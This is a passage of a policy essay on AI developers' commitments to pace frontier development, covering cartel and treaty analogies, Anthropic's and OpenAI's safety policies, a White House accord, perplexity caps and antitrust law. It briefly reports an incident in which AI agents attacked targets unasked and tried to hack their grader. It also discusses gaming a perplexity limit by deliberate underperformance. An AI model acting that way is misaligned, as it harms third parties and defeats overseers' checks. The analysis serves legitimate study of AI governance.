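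Later deadlines for newcomers might suit an AI agreement well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing developer adds no risk, so leaders could let a newcomer continue at full speed and require it to pace its development only once it reached the safety threshold. The newcomer would give up nothing until it had caught up, but the leaders would have to give up their lead.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

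| | Private cartels | De Beers | Nuclear regime | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could others see a breach? | Usually, from shared sales data | Yes, when stones were sold outside the London channel | At declared sites, but some secret programmes escaped notice for years | Yes, from trade records and measurements of the air |
| Was there something scarce to withhold? | Sometimes, such as graphite or patents | Diamond deposits, until others found new ones | Bomb material and the plants to make it | Substitutes and access to members' markets |
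| Who paid newcomers? | Members, if anyone | De Beers | Countries offering civilian technology and protection | Richer countries, through the fund |
| Who enforced the terms? | The members themselves | De Beers, by flooding the market | Mainly the superpowers | Member governments, through trade |

Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air without the offender's permission. Even so, emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012, and scientists did not report the rise until 2018. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The six-year delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly, but an AI developer could take the lead in much less time.

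Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, but the world learned how large its secret programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. An evaluator who sees only the training runs that a developer chooses to disclose could miss a breach in the same way. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes a common verdict on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it has limited the spread of weapons overall but failed against determined states. One determined AI developer might be enough to restart the race.

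**Withholding something scarce.** Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to bomb-grade uranium, because only a few companies can make them and large clusters are hard to hide. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls roughly sixfold a year, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall that fast. Chip controls therefore delay a newcomer less than controls on nuclear material do, at least if the newcomer is content to match an older model. Trade limits also have a gap, because members can refuse to buy a newcomer's services but can't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

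**Paying newcomers.** The ozone fund covered compliance costs for countries that were poor enough, and used little enough of the chemicals, to qualify. Nobody could found a new country to claim the money. AI companies are easier to found, so a fund that compensated them for lost profits would attract more of them, as in the buyout models. Paying only for newcomers' safety tests or security would attract fewer, because a company would gain little by entering the market for that money. It would also give newcomers less reason to accept the agreement, since they would still lose what they could have earned by racing.

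**Enforcement.** Governments enforced the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear treaty, and they could restrict trade or withdraw military protection. Companies have no such powers. Their penalties are the ones cartels used, such as refusing to deal with an outsider or joining together to buy it. Most cartels agreed on prices or market shares, which are easier to define than a pace of research, though some carmakers have colluded over technology. Courts would not enforce the cartels' agreements, and since the 1990s the authorities have become much better at finding them. Of the 81 convicted cartels, 66 ended through an investigation or a member's confession, five times as many as ended because of outsiders and cheating combined.

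## The AI developers' own commitments since 2018

AI developers have promised since 2018 to hold back under certain conditions. Companies made the early promises individually, and each decided for itself whether the conditions applied. Several leaders first endorsed a slower pace together in 2026. Rivals can rely on such a promise if they can see when someone breaks it, breaking it brings no advantage, someone would actually punish the breach, the terms cover everyone able to race, and the parties can revise them. No promise so far meets all five requirements.

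### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its charter in April 2018. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

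This goes further than any later promise in one respect, because a developer that joins its rival leaves the race altogether. Armstrong and colleagues recommended this kind of merger to reduce the danger.

The clause's weak point is its trigger, because OpenAI itself judges whether the rival shares the right values, is careful enough, and has a better than even chance of success. If one OpenAI executive puts that chance at 45 percent and another puts it at 55, they disagree about whether the company should give up its business, and no measurement can settle the matter in time. The rival must also be ahead, so two developers making equal progress could both reach AGI without the clause applying.

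Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). No outsider can penalise the company for deciding that the condition doesn't apply.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The clause has had no visible effect on competition. One could argue that it should have by now, since Anthropic presents itself as a safety-conscious project and its chief executive thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI. The wording supports both positions, so the clause is of little use as a commitment.

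### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a better trigger. The company sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause until they were ready. The trigger depended on Anthropic's own models, which it could test, rather than on a guess about a rival's prospects. But Anthropic also wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and could change the policy.

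In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that, "fingers crossed", the company's commitments had "held up pretty well". Its models were still at the second level, so the policy had not yet required the most expensive safeguards.

An October 2024 version of the policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

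The reasoning is the same as in the case of a third firm that never slows down: once somebody else determines the danger, restraint costs money and buys no safety. But the provision lets the least careful capable developer loosen everyone else's standards, and diffusion makes such a developer more likely to appear. Suppose each outsider has a 10 percent chance per year, independently of the others, of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is

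$$1-0.9^n,$$

which is 10 percent with one outsider, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. The company argued that if only the careful developers paused, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

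Anthropic's remaining pause provision depends on what other developers do. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a sensible position for firms that prefer to pace themselves if their rivals do, and it can help two such firms coordinate. But it is useless without verification, and "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise.

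The change also affects how much rivals should trust Anthropic's later pledges. The company withdrew a commitment at about the time it threatened to become burdensome, which is when a commitment matters. In its favour, Anthropic announced the change publicly, so rivals could respond at once and it didn't gain the head start that a secret breach would have given it.

### From a staff petition to the chief executives

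*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names on the statement, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who runs a smaller developer, Safe Superintelligence.

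OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need for a slower pace, Axios reported. A Democratic congressman soon backed the statement and called for mandatory rules in a press release (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

The signatories promised nothing about their own work, so the statement contains no commitment that anyone could breach. It may still make later promises easier to check, because a developer that secretly speeds up needs its researchers to keep quiet, and more than a thousand researchers at AI developers have now endorsed the case for pacing.

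On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

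The essay proposes three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its commitments, and they look at how it trains models as well as at the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
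3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan addresses the five requirements better than anything before it. Evaluators would make a breach easier to detect, and the other two steps would extend the terms to more developers. The plan doesn't specify a penalty, and in September it gave no figure for the slower pace.

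The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours. Such a quick endorsement required almost no sacrifice. Each executive can infer from it that the others at least want people to think they would slow down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models even modest confidence in a rival's willingness to stop can matter. But an executive who intended to race would also have had good reason to agree.

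Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia isn't one of the leaders in the race, but it sells chips to most of them and can sell to newcomers too. An agreement that relies on keeping computing power from outsiders would need Nvidia's help or a law forcing it to comply. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in a fast race among many buyers.

Washington was hostile at first and called the idea a hoax, Parekh writes. Subscribers to the companies' products sued the companies within a week. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump then turned down calls for joint work on safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The hotline does not limit how fast Chinese or American developers can move.

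### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the White House obtained signatures from six companies on a different kind of promise. Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

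The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then sets out four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
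2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. A developer could double its speed the day after signing and still comply fully, as long as its controls kept working. The Accord's opening principle also makes every company answer for itself, whereas in a non-racing agreement each party's restraint depends on the others'.

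The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival might never hear of a failure. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more like the finished job.

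The Accord has more members than the September exchange did. Huang signed it although he had opposed pacing, and so did Zuckerberg, who had wanted no part of an "AI OPEC". Barrett's work on environmental treaties may explain why, since many countries sign a treaty only when it requires little more of them than they would have done anyway. The Accord probably involves somewhat more than that, because an outside audit costs money and may turn up something embarrassing. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leadership had disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. An independent auditor might have taken those concerns further.

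The government has since set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word, but they are still free to race.

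### Fourteen days, six weeks and ninety days

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set a specific period for pacing. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer.

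He proposes that legislation require a much longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference between the two figures as a sign of pressure on developers to keep up with each other and satisfy investors.

A waiting period costs less than its length suggests, because research continues without the new model. Suppose AI makes research $k$ times as fast as people could manage alone. Even if a developer gave up all AI help for $w$ days, it would lose

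$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days of progress at its usual speed. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At $k = 2$, a wait of 14 days costs at most seven days of progress. The real loss is smaller, since Anthropic can go on using its previous model. The formula also shows what is attractive about the idea. If AI came to speed up research tenfold, the same 14 days could cost up to 12.6 days, so the limit becomes stricter as AI does more of the work.

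The difference between 14 and 90 days matters most if the other developers don't wait. The next table assumes that the leader trains a new frontier model every four months (an invented figure) and that its rival never slows down. It uses the largest possible loss at $k = 2$, so the rival would catch up no sooner than the table shows.

| Waiting period | Progress lost per model | Rival two months behind catches up after | Rival eight months behind catches up after |
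|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 35 months | 139 months |
| 60 days | 30 days | 8 months | 32 months |
| 90 days | 45 days | 5 months | 22 months |

Anthropic can sustain the 14-day wait alone almost indefinitely. With a 90-day wait, it could lose its lead over an American rival within half a year, but losing its lead over a typical Chinese rival would take nearly two years. That is a reasonable argument for legally requiring all American developers to adopt the longer wait at the same time. It also means rivals can learn little from the voluntary version about how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

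Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, finds the company's offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, even if all progress halted during each of them. That is well short of the "even an extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain for alignment research. Over six generations, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which could come close to Amodei's goal under generous assumptions.

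Outsiders can't easily check the wait either, because it concerns what employees do with an unreleased model. Only an embedded evaluator could catch a breach, and even they would have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. Amodei observes that developers have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and the same code may help both a safety project and the next model.

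Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

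Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Researchers can use some of the time to prepare the next run or improve existing models, but the delay still sets a developer back several times as much as one 14-day wait.

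**The proposed law.** The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training. The law would require embedded evaluators. The last principle, pacing, would stop a developer from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

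A law of this kind is still only a proposal, but it would provide what the voluntary promises lack. It would punish a breach without requiring rivals to start a race in response, and it would apply to American newcomers as soon as they reached the frontier, even if they had promised nothing. An agency could revise the terms without giving the leading developers a way to release each other from them.

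### A limit measured by perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They would measure progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

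Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$. Over a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options. If it improves to one fifth, its perplexity falls to 5. Because perplexity falls as a model improves, an agreed limit would be a minimum, and a developer that wanted to go below it would first have to prove that its safeguards were good enough.

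A cap on perplexity is attractive because everyone would know the limit. Schelling advised building a bargain around something observable, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments groups avoided disaster much more often when they knew the threshold exactly. Developers can also measure perplexity early, before they turn a base model into a product. Unlike a cap on computing power, a cap on perplexity would also account for better algorithms, at least those that improve text prediction.

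Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the limit could put all its spare computing power into reinforcement learning and keep advancing.

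Gaming is a more serious problem with a perplexity limit than with ordinary benchmarks. Developers usually want a high score and have to work for it, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are, and doing badly on purpose is easy. For instance, a developer could leave texts like those in the test out of the training data, or submit an earlier version of the model.

The choice of units for measuring perplexity creates another loophole. Suppose a model gives a test text a probability of $10^{-300}$. The perplexity is 10 if the developer's system divides the text into 300 tokens, but about 32 if it divides the text into 200 longer tokens, even though the prediction is equally good. Measuring per character would close this loophole. Closing the others would require evaluators who can see which model a developer really uses and what went into its training.

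Someone also has to choose the text. OpenAI used its own unpublished code for the record it released in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Private text is a good test because nobody else can train on it. But other developers can't run the test without the text, and OpenAI's models may be unusually familiar with OpenAI's habits. A neutral evaluator could keep a secret collection of texts and test every developer's models on it.

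Perplexity might work as one of several limits, alongside tests of dangerous abilities. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept a broader set of measures. For now, both companies think capability thresholds should depend on safeguards, but they disagree about how to measure capability and who should enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman propose an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law.

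### Which promises cost something

Insincere developers can make a statement of intent as easily as sincere ones. Delaying is harder for a developer that cares only about winning, so a delay is some evidence about the developer's priorities. The next table sorts the main commitments by what the developer has to give up.

| Commitment | What it costs the developer | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
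| OpenAI's charter clause | Nothing until OpenAI decides that the trigger applies | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Nothing until rivals verifiably slow down | Rivals, if monitoring exists by then |
| The September endorsements | Nothing | Nobody, because they contain no limit |
| The White House Accord | Staff, audit fees and some embarrassment | Auditors and the company's board |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Secrecy | The evaluators and perhaps the public |
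| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to a week of progress per model | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Up to six weeks of its lead | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Revenue | Everyone |

The last row refers to another measure from the November essay. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves the filters that detect misuse. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

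These measures are real sacrifices, but they aren't made entirely for the rest of the industry, because a company whose main asset is its model weights has to protect them from thieves anyway. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though many things can move a share price in a morning. Altman has said that OpenAI will put off its own stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". That may also be a sacrifice, but OpenAI was raising private money at the same time.

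None of these sacrifices binds anyone in the future. Anthropic can start pretraining in January, shorten the wait or send its staff back, just as it rewrote its scaling policy. No developer in this record has made the stronger kind of commitment Schelling described, an irreversible one. The delay can make rivals more confident that Anthropic is the type of firm that sometimes stops. That confidence is useful, particularly between two leaders, but it does nothing to restrain developers who have made no promise.

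Amodei hopes that good practices will spread without an agreement, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but thinks that Anthropic also pulls others into the race for capabilities. The method depends on companies competing for the same researchers, so it should work well between Anthropic and OpenAI, less well on a developer in Beijing, and hardly at all on one that recruits people who dislike caution.

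### Developers outside every promise

In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. Less than two years later, he wrote about a sizable number of actors. The Accord's six signatories are all American (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), and the Accord doesn't limit their pace. No Chinese developer has joined any of the arrangements above, although some of them are well under a year behind the leaders.

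Developers of open-weight models can promise to stop releasing weights, but they can't withdraw those that people have already downloaded. The leading developers disagree about what to do about this. Willison reports that in July a group of companies signed a letter praising open models. Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days later. It asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

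Companies that don't exist yet can't sign anything, and even an existing one can be easy to overlook. For example, Sutskever signed the July statement, but his company isn't among the six in the Accord.

Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States can slow down safely, because its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and it can hold China back by other means, chiefly controls on chips. He supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that the democracies' main task was to avoid squandering their lead in computing power. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that export controls didn't really conflict with his fear of a race, and that the race he feared was one between equally matched countries.

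The size of the lead limits this argument. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American developers moved at half speed while Chinese ones kept up full speed without copying, the lead would be gone in 12 to 24 months. It would last longer if chip controls improved or if Chinese developers depended on copying. The plan's third step, an understanding with Beijing, would have to be ready before the lead was gone, and Trump has so far rejected joint work on safety.

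His critics object to different parts. Mowshowitz accepts the answer on China and supports the bills as far as he knows them, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate. Häggström rejects the conditions themselves, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever OpenAI or anyone else does. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have answered him.

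The dispute is about what other developers would do if Anthropic stopped. If none followed, a rival a few months behind would soon reach the same point, so the world would gain those few months at most. It could gain far more if the stop persuaded governments or other leaders to act. Either outcome is possible in the models, depending on whether the remaining developers are willing to stop once they see someone else do it. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of that willingness, since its rivals learned of it on 30 November and can decide before January whether to match it.

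## Antitrust law on an agreement to slow down

OpenAI breaks no antitrust law if it reads about Anthropic's six-week delay and decides on its own to match it. But if the two companies first agree to wait, that agreement may break American law, even though the delay and the reasons for it are the same. A firm that will slow down only if its rivals do needs such an agreement.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

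Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, certain kinds of agreement are illegal whatever the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements between competitors to limit output are another. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement exists. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same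 benefit. Defendants win most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

A joint limit on AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who pause together are promising each other not to build or launch anything new for a while. Pacing is less drastic than a pause, but car makers that agreed to build 80 cars each instead of 100 would also be limiting output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts "ordinarily" condemn such limits per se. In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its members, and the colleges' association still lost.

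The government can prosecute per se violations as crimes. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, and companies face fines that can reach $100 million or more. Customers can sue for treble damages (three times their loss), and each member of the agreement is liable for the whole amount. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer couldn't sue a rival for breaking its promise to slow down.

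The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is fixed. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if they all sign a formal agreement. As a compromise, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product.

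Clear terms, verification and penalties make a promise to slow down believable, but an antitrust plaintiff would also use them to prove that the agreement exists.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. If OpenAI merely stopped competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, it would be acting alone. But it also promised to assist the rival, and the rival would presumably have to accept that help. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that a court might then find an illegal agreement to restrict output.

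### Safety as a defence

The case that worries lawyers most is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

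The trial court had made no finding on whether price competition between engineers was dangerous, and the Supreme Court didn't think it needed one. It held that Congress had already decided that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and that judges couldn't reopen the question for one industry. It added that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". This reasoning would make it hard for AI developers to defend an agreement to slow down on safety grounds.

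The decision does leave some room for cooperation, because the Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules can be lawful if they regulate competition and promote it. Developers who agreed to publish safety tests in the same format, so that customers could compare them, could use this argument. The argument is much harder to make for a limit on how capable models may become.

### The car makers that held back cleaner cars

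The closest precedents concern pollution. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share patents on such equipment without royalties. A company that invented a better device would therefore gain no lead over the others, so none of them had much reason to hurry. Gan's model predicts the same loss of urgency when AI developers publish everything immediately.

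The government also alleged that the companies had agreed on when to install the devices. They could have installed a device to reduce crankcase fumes in cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but allegedly agreed to wait until 1963. They also told California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the car makers were able to fit their own to the 1966 models. Newcomers had therefore ended that delay years before the government sued.

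The companies settled in September 1969, before trial, without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to end the joint arrangements and to license their patents free of charge. The settlement didn't decide any question of law, so the case is better evidence of which agreements the government will challenge than of how a court would rule on them.

The European Commission's decision of July 2021 has more legal weight. Between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about systems that inject a urea solution, AdBlue, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies coordinated their tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and so assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although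 they had the technology to do so.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of markets. It reduced the fines by 20 percent because this kind of case was new, and later offenders can't expect the same reduction. The European treaties also list limits on "technical development" among their examples of forbidden agreements, and an agreement to slow AI development fits that description closely.

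Daimler would have been fined about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. An AI developer that wanted to resume racing could likewise report the agreement to the authorities and leave its partners to pay the fines. Antitrust law therefore makes an illegal agreement less stable as well as more expensive.

### Is it different to slow down the danger itself?

A pacing agreement would hold back technology that endangers the public, whereas the companies in both pollution cases held back technology that protected it. In those cases, more competition would have meant cleaner air, so nobody had to choose between competition and public health. With AI, a court might have to choose, and the two precedents don't settle how it should.

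Developers could also defend pacing as good for their own customers. Suppose racing would give customers a service worth 130 next year, but with a 30 percent chance of a disaster that closes the whole market, for an expected value of 91. If pacing would give them a service worth 100 with no such risk, they are better off with the agreement. These numbers are invented, but the argument has the right legal form because it justifies the restraint by what customers get rather than by some other goal.

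The reasoning in *Professional Engineers* also fits AI less well than it fits engineering. A client who cares about safety can get a safe building by choosing a careful engineer, but choosing a careful AI developer doesn't protect a customer from a disaster that a careless developer causes. Competition can't supply that kind of safety, because no single company can sell it.

Some later cases support flexibility. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement among leading universities on how much financial aid to offer students. It ordered the trial court to weigh the agreement's social benefits, including wider access to education, under a full rule-of-reason analysis. The Supreme Court has also said that judges should reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well, and no American court has ruled on an agreement to slow down a technology because it might cause a catastrophe.

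The plain wording of *Professional Engineers*, however, counts against a safety defence. The Court knew that badly designed bridges also kill people who never hired the engineer. AI customers pay for more capable models, so an agreement to improve models more slowly restricts the most important thing the companies compete on. Judges would also have to decide how likely a disaster is, when the developers disagree. If judges accepted an unproven danger as a defence, chemical makers and drug companies would soon use safety arguments to defend cartels.

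Courts have trouble counting harm to outsiders under antitrust law. After the 1969 settlement, farmers whose crops had been damaged by smog tried to sue the car makers under antitrust law. An appeals court refused because their losses were outside the market where competition had allegedly been restrained. A court that takes this view may be equally unwilling to count an agreement's benefits to outsiders.

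European law is a little more open to the argument, because it exempts a restrictive agreement if the benefits are large enough, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and some competition remains. In 1999 the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to jointly stop producing and importing their least efficient models, since it estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Like an agreement to slow down AI, this one was meant to limit harm from a product, but energy use is easy to measure, and the manufacturers could still compete to make better machines.

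An American court today would probably rule against an explicit agreement among leading American AI companies to limit capabilities. The companies might avoid the per se rule by arguing that AI is different, but to win under the rule of reason, they would still need a judge to accept a kind of benefit that the Supreme Court has refused to consider.

### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic* may be a first test of these arguments. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, but they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They make a single claim, under Section 1, and ask for treble damages and an injunction.

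The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani reports. They don't dispute that a company may slow down by itself, or that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and they don't need to if the per se rule applies.

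**Proving an agreement.** The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas most plaintiffs in such cases look for secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. Courts don't require a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors proposing restrictions, and put all eight names on each letter. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court found an agreement because each knew the plan needed all of them.

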